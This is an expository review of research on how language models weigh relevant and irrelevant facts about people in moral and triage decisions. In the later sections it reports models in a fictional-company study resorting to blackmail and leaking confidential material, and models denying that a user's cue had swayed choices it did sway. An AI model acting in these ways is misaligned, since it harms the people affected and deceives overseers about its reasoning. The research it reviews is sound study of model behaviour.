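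Suppose cars give priority to doctors, who make up 1 per cent of pedestrians and carry a transmitter to identify themselves. At first every signal is genuine. If 1 per cent of the other pedestrians then buy a fake, nearly half of the signals are false. If 10 per cent do, only about one signal in eleven comes from a doctor. The detector works as well as before, but a signal is now much weaker evidence that someone is a doctor. Checking each transmitter against a register would solve this, though it would bring back the surveillance.

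Some facts are easier to fake than others. People can't change their age to gain priority, although a short adult might dress like a child. The number of people on each path is also hard to fake, and people would have to stand next to strangers to benefit from it. A medical diagnosis is easier to exaggerate. Some transplant centres, for example, have misreported how ill their patients were.

Some changes in behaviour would be welcome. If cars gave more protection to people who crossed on green, people would earn it by crossing on green, as traffic law already requires. Designers can therefore ask how people would change their behaviour if cars took a particular fact into account. For example, more people would carry transmitters if cars protected them more for it, and fewer would wear helmets if doing so meant cars protected them less.

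### Systems that ask questions

When there is time, a system that lacks a fact can ask for it. ClarifyDelphi, a research system from 2023, did this for everyday moral judgements. It built on Delphi, a language model trained to judge short descriptions of actions. Lying to a friend, for instance, is usually wrong but may be acceptable if it protects the friend's life. Before any judgement was made, ClarifyDelphi would therefore ask why the person lied.

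Its designers trained it to prefer questions whose possible answers would lead to different judgements. Software generated hypothetical answers to each question, Delphi judged the action in light of each answer, and the training rewarded the question more the further apart these judgements were. Good's theorem supports this approach, since an observation has value only if some result would change the choice. Learning why B ran into the road could change the verdict on B, unlike learning the colour of B's coat.

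The value of the hospital's 75 per cent test depends on how often its result changes the decision and how much is gained when it does. The same is true of asking why someone ran into the road. If only one person in a thousand who does so is saving a child, the answer will almost always be the expected one, so the question may not be worth asking even if the possible answers differ greatly.

General-purpose language models can now ask such questions in ordinary conversation if someone instructs them to. This is useful when a model is advising an official on which of two families to evacuate first. If the official has mentioned only that one family has a baby, the model can ask whether anyone in the other family is unable to walk, and how long the road will stay open. It should ask the same questions about both families, so that neither gains an advantage because the official described it more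 fully.

The model cannot check the answers it gets, and a relative may exaggerate someone's difficulty walking if they know it will move the family up the list. Each question can also delay a vehicle's departure. The model should therefore stop asking once no likely answer would change its advice, or once the delay would do more harm than a better choice could prevent.

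## How language models respond to details about people

If an official asks a language model which of two families to evacuate first, the model should probably change its answer on learning that someone in one family cannot walk, but not on learning that the family's front door is green. More generally, its answer should change when a relevant fact changes and stay the same when only an irrelevant one does. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) hold AI systems to a two-sided standard of this kind in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*.

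A system can easily meet half of the standard. A tester could take 100 choices between two people and change a decisive fact in each, then return to the original 100 and change an irrelevant detail in each.

| System | Answers that change with a decisive fact | Answers that change with an irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first person mentioned | 0 | 0 |
| Picks at random | About 50 | About 50 |
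| Good judge | 100 | 0 |

A system that always picks the first person never changes its answer, while one that picks at random changes its answer by chance for half of the decisive facts. Few facts are decisive on their own, so researchers usually ask a model the same question many times and measure how much a fact changes the share of answers favoring each person. Testers must also decide beforehand which facts are relevant, which is easy for a detail like a green door but hard for age.

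### Consequences, suffering and family ties

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Adrian Sauter and Mona Schirmer tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a common moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers then changed the description in one of three ways, by spelling out a benefit of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or making the victims the decision-maker's family. They asked about each version 60 times, varying the form of the question and the order of the options.

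Without the additions, 19 of the 22 models mostly kept to the rules. The additions made nearly all of them more likely to break a rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Strict models shifted about as much as lenient ones. The additions also shifted the answers of 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas, by 12.2 points for family ties, 10.5 for suffering and 8.3 for consequences. Spelling out the consequences had the largest effect on most models, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to suffering and family ties.

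A model could agree with people about the plain dilemmas without changing its answers in the same cases as they did. GPT-4o mini matched the majority view in 65 per cent of the plain dilemmas, but for family ties the correlation between its shifts and people's was only 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Much of this may not be sensitivity to relevant facts. The researchers kept the available actions, the number of people and the main outcomes the same in every version. Killing the leader saves the hostages whether or not the description mentions their screams, so a judge who had understood the plain version would have little reason to change their answer. Family ties do change the facts, but they give only a relative a reason to choose differently. A rescuer may owe more to her own child, but an official choosing between two families of strangers has no such duty to either. Sauter and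 Schirmer also acknowledge that they did not test irrelevant additions, so any extra sentence might have caused some of the shift.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) varied the seriousness of a crime, which nearly everyone accepts as relevant. In each case someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. The assaults range from a shove in a hallway to a beating that breaks bones. The culprit is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness. Six models answered 1,296 prompts, which asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, or whether the model itself would.

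The models chose reporting more often when the crime was worse and less often when the culprit was closer to the witness. When asked what is right, every model had a median reporting rate above 90 per cent. The rates they predicted for people were much lower and depended more on the relationship. For example, o3-mini answered that it is right to report a best friend for burglary, but predicted that loyalty would stop people from doing so. The models' answers about what they themselves would do were close to their answers about what is right.

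This last result could equally be a strength, although the study treats it as a weakness because the models predict loyalty but their own decisions don't reflect it. Someone who expects people to shield their friends can still think that a man who broke another's bones should face the police. An adviser should keep predictions separate from judgements, unless loyalty does give the witness a reason to stay silent.

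### Friends, criminals and past deeds

*Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 models with the public on 27 trolley cases from a website where visitors vote. In one case, a trolley is heading for your best friend, and you can divert it to kill a stranger instead. The public cast about 10 million votes, 75 per cent of them for killing the stranger. All the models except Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3 let the friend die. In another case, the trolley is heading for a good citizen, and you can divert it to kill a criminal. The public voted to kill the criminal 82 per cent of the time, but most models again did not divert the trolley.

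An exclusion rule could explain these answers, but so could a reluctance to kill one person to save one other. In both cases, the person the public prefers will die unless somebody pulls the lever, so a reluctant model might do nothing even if it gave weight to friendship or a criminal record. Swapping the two people would not separate these explanations, because either kind of model could still do nothing. A tester could instead add people to the main track until the model diverts the trolley. If the model gives no weight to a criminal record, the number of people needed should be the same whether the person on the side track is a criminal or a good citizen.

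The criminal's record in that case describes a person at risk, whereas *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) examines the record of the person making the choice. The prompt lists what someone called Alex has done, then presents a new decision between self-interest and a moral aim. According to the study, this history can affect what models choose. That would be reasonable if the model were predicting what Alex will do, but a mistake if it were working out what Alex ought to do, since having lied before is no reason to lie again.

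### Unrelated stories

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models ignore details that shouldn't affect a moral decision. The researchers collected 30 short stories and 30 images with no bearing on the dilemmas. A third were pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. A story might describe a picnic or a foul smell. The researchers put a story before each dilemma and checked whether the model's answer changed. Some dilemmas were hard, and others had an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run.

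The headline result, that unrelated material shifted moral judgements by over 30 per cent even in clear-cut cases, comes from one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, after unpleasant stories. Every kind of story, even a pleasant one, made this model less likely to choose the right action than no story did. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones reduced right choices in the clear-cut cases by at most slightly more than 10 per cent in any of the four models. Much of Llama's decline therefore seems to have come from the extra text, whatever its mood.

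Three of the four models were small enough to run on a good home computer. The judgements of the fourth, GPT-4.1, changed much less. The stories had no significant effect on it in two of the three sets of cases, the ones where models judged other people's behaviour. The researchers tried the images on only two small models, and the images generally had weaker effects than the stories. An official has reason to worry about a small, cheap model that reads a long and distressing file before giving advice, but these results are weak evidence about large models.

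### Stating who someone is, or leaving it to be inferred

Sex and ethnicity should not affect most decisions, and a tester can check whether they do by adding them to a description. But in real records, a model often has to infer them from names or medical histories. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, asked whether it matters if a model is told these details or has to infer them. They gave 14 models 100 everyday dilemmas in three forms. One contained nothing about identity, and another gave each person a label such as "woman, Hispanic". The third replaced the labels with a logic puzzle that had only one solution, with clues such as "A is not a woman" and "Exactly 2 people are Asian".

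Human raters marked which option in each dilemma was better for the person described. The researchers took the cases in which a model chose that option without being told who the person was, and counted how often it switched once it was told. They counted switches in the person's favour in the same way.

On average, switches against the person were 4.4 percentage points more common with the puzzle than with the label, while switches in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points. Misreading the puzzles does not alone explain this shift, since nearly all the models solved more than 93 per cent of the hard ones, and the shift remained when the researchers looked only at correct solutions. The effect was largest in small models, while GPT-4o became more favourable to the people described.

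Shafiei and colleagues conclude that models behave fairly when a case looks like a fairness test and less fairly when it does not. They argue that confusion alone would have increased both kinds of switch. But a puzzle might make a model more severe in general, which would also increase only one kind. The results for separate groups leave this possibility open, because men and white people fared worse as well as women and Hispanic people. A comparison with puzzles about something trivial, such as the colour of each person's shirt, would help to test this explanation. The study still gives hospitals a good reason not to rely on tests that label every patient's ethnicity, since their own records may convey it in other ways.

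Tests using clinical tasks have also found that models respond to stated identities. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* varied patients' sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance in tasks given to three Chinese models. One model, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication and recommended transferring uninsured patients more often than insured ones. Sauter and Schirmer cite a 2025 study by Sorin and colleagues that also found models' moral judgements change with social and demographic details. A patient's sex can be medically relevant, so a difference in treatment is not always a bias, but pain relief should depend on how much pain the patient is in.

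*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that larger models come steadily closer to the preferences that visitors expressed on the Moral Machine website. Those visitors tended to spare executives over homeless people, but they mostly rejected that preference when they could say that status should not matter. A model that matches the preference more closely is therefore worse on social status by the visitors' own standard.

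### Pressure that backfires

A user may also press a model to favour one group. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) had models from five families choose which of two groups to save from death. The groups had between one and ten members and differed in sex, age, wealth, nationality or handedness. The researchers then added a cue favouring one group and, in a separate run, the same cue favouring the other. In one cue, the user says "I personally would prefer to save" one of the groups. Another appeals to what a thoughtful assistant would do.

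The cues shifted choices by 15 percentage points on average, whereas repeating the questions without a cue shifted them by about 1 point. Sometimes the shift went against the cue. DeepSeek normally chose to save six old people over five young ones. It saved the young in five of eight runs after a cue in favour of the young, but also in six of eight after a cue in favour of the old.

Of the statistically significant effects in this experiment, 17.7 per cent backfired in this way. The rate was 75 per cent for GPT-5.2 when it answered without first reasoning in writing. When models did write out their reasoning, they often described the cue as a push towards discrimination and then overcorrected. Resisting the push was sensible, but the models should then have decided as they would have without the cue. An official who asked such a model to look after elderly residents could leave them worse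 off than if she had said nothing.

The researchers also asked some models afterwards whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them. In 78 per cent of the significant backfires, the model identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice. GPT-5.2 typically did this, while DeepSeek usually acknowledged the effect in the group-saving task. Running the case again without the cue is therefore a much better test of bias than asking the model.

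Matched cues, which press a model to favour one group or the other, can expose a bias that swapping the groups alone would miss. In 44 per cent of the conditions where a model showed no detectable preference between two groups, it yielded more to cues favouring one group than to cues favouring the other.

In the group-saving task, written reasoning reduced the effect of emotional appeals, role-play and users' stated preferences by 65 per cent on average, but it more than tripled the effect of showing models three earlier choices that all favoured one group. The models treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule and looked for a reason to follow it. This could be dangerous if a hospital used past cases to guide a model. Given the Seattle committee's decisions, for example, the model might infer that churchgoers come first and apply that rule more consistently than the committee did.

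### Finding the facts that matter

Most of these experiments used short descriptions in which nearly every sentence matters, without the irrelevant detail that fills a real file. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested six models on cases that include such detail. They asked the models to name the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why each mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. About 590 people then compared pairs of answers without being told who had written them.

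With twelve cases from published research, the models did as well as ordinary people or better on every task. The researchers then wrote twelve new cases that left out morally loaded words and surrounded the important facts with irrelevant detail. A second panel of similar size judged the answers to these cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model now did worse than ordinary people at naming the relevant features, while the other three models did about as well as people.

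The differences are moderate, although the researchers call this a striking reversal. The researchers scored the answers with the Bradley-Terry model, which Freedman and colleagues used for kidney patients. By these scores, a judge would prefer GPT-4o's list of features to one from an ordinary person 58 per cent of the time in the published cases, and would prefer Claude's 41 per cent of the time in the new ones. The human answers were also better than average, because the researchers had picked the best of several for each case.

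Professional philosophers did no better than ordinary people on any of the tasks. That may be because the judges were also ordinary people, who might not have rewarded points that only a philosopher would raise.

When an official has described one family in more detail than the other, it is important to notice what information is missing. Four of the six models did this better than ordinary people in the published cases. In the new cases, only Gemini 1.5 Flash was clearly better than ordinary people, though it was among the worst at naming the relevant features. A model can apparently ask good questions about a case while overlooking important facts already in it.

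A 2026 study by the same research group had more encouraging results. Kilov and colleagues tested eight newer models on 1,000 cases, with and without irrelevant details, unrelated chat histories or the distracting stories that Shaw and colleagues had used. The models listed much the same features despite these additions, although the number of features often changed. Software compared the meaning of the two lists, so nobody had to judge whether either was correct.

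Newer models may simply be better, but differences between the cases could also explain the contrast. The researchers removed morally loaded words from the 2025 cases, whereas in 2026 they used a dictionary of moral vocabulary to select the clearest examples of each moral concern. A model could do well on the second set by responding to words such as "betrayed" and still miss a plain statement that an old man has not answered his door for three days. Models that name the same features may also make different decisions. The models that Shaw and colleagues tested might have listed the right considerations after a distressing story but weighed them differently.

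### Adjusting a model's sensitivity

Designers who think a model responds too much or too little to some kind of fact can try to change this directly. Sauter and Schirmer did so with *activation steering*, which alters a model's internal numbers while it is working. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of dilemmas, one plain and one with an addition such as a family tie, and recorded the numbers at one stage of processing. Subtracting the plain version from the other gave the difference that the addition made. They averaged these differences over many pairs, giving more weight to pairs in which the addition had made the model more likely to break the rule. If *h* is the list of numbers for a new dilemma and *s* is the average difference, steering replaces *h* with

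*h* + α*s*

and then rescales the result to its original overall size. A positive α makes the model respond more to that kind of addition, and a negative α makes it respond less.

Steering worked in both directions on 32 dilemmas that the researchers had set aside. It lowered the model's scores on general tests of knowledge, language and ethics by 1 to 3 percentage points. Written instructions to emphasise a kind of fact had less effect than the strongest steering. Instructions to ignore a kind of fact worked better than steering only when that fact was about consequences. Designers can also set the strength of steering, which they can't do with a written instruction.

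Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal system might need less sensitivity to context and a personal assistant more. But a single setting applies to every case. Reducing the response to family ties would stop an official's model from favouring the mayor's relatives, but might also stop it from taking into account that a small child should travel with her mother. At the strongest negative settings, the average effect reversed, so added details that had encouraged rule-breaking now discouraged it. To make a model ignore a fact, designers would have to find the setting at which the fact has no effect, and that setting may differ between dilemmas.

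It is also hard to know what a set of internal numbers represents. Earlier searches had found components that react to phrases such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". These components might respond to the moral content, to the judgement the model is about to make, or merely to the word "morally". *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each phrase with a version that ends at "is", across 14 models. Anyone who steers a model needs a similar check, because a setting that seems to control sensitivity to suffering might only control sensitivity to emotional words, and so have no effect on how the model responds to a plainly worded report of a dying patient.

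### From answers to actions

Nearly all of these results come from hypothetical choices between two options. Shaw and colleagues cut some answers off after a few characters, and Blandfort and colleagues removed "unknown" as an option in one test. A model in real use could instead ask a question, suggest a compromise or decline to choose. A bias that appears in a forced choice may therefore never affect a real decision, but it is still a warning to anyone who plans to let a model rank patients.

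A model's good answers to moral questions are weaker evidence of how it will act than its bad answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on models that take actions, describes a gap between what models say is right and what they do. Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave models harmless business goals in a fictional company, along with access to email and sensitive information. Models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to malicious acts such as blackmail or leaking confidential material. A model that condemned blackmail in a questionnaire might still have blackmailed someone in this experiment.

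Libert and colleagues tested both halves of the two-sided standard on nine of the most capable models, in simulations where the model had to act. In one, a model monitors a factory where a chemical leak is developing. It is told to wait for a legal review, but an engineer asks it to intervene at once. In another, it provides technical support to a confused elderly customer who has turned down an upgrade because of the cost, and must decide whether to recommend one. In a third, a customer of a financial company wants a direct answer about what data the company holds, but the model is told to send people to the privacy policy.

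The researchers worded each situation in five ways without changing any relevant fact. They also raised the stakes in five steps. The leak grew until it threatened a school, and the price of the upgrade rose to half the customer's monthly pension. A consistent model should change its decision at most once as the stakes rise, and not at all when the situation is only reworded. In further versions, everyone involved agreed on what to do and the model had permission to do it, so there was a right answer. The researchers ran each model 10,500 times.

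No model met the standard in all three situations, and doing well in one did not predict doing well in another. In the worst case, rewording alone changed how often a model took an action by 99 percentage points, from almost never to nearly always. The usual effect may be much smaller, since this is the largest of many comparisons, but a low average would not help an elderly customer whose model had been given an unfavorable wording.

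Libert and colleagues conclude that agents built on language models are not yet the kind of thing anyone can meaningfully align with human values. This goes too far, since a company could choose one wording, test it thoroughly and use it every time. That would make the system more predictable without making it a good judge, because another equally accurate wording might have produced the opposite policy. Fixing the wording would also do little for a system that reads free text, because each doctor or official describes people in their own words.

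Larger and newer models seem steadier in some respects. The distracting stories mostly did not change GPT-4.1's answers, and in the study by Shafiei and colleagues, the most advanced models' answers changed least when the models had to infer identity. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed moral rules more strictly and responded less to context than their predecessors. By the two-sided standard, responding less to context is an improvement only if the context was irrelevant. A model that gave an official the same advice whatever she told it about the two families would pass every test of steadiness, but its advice would be no use to her.
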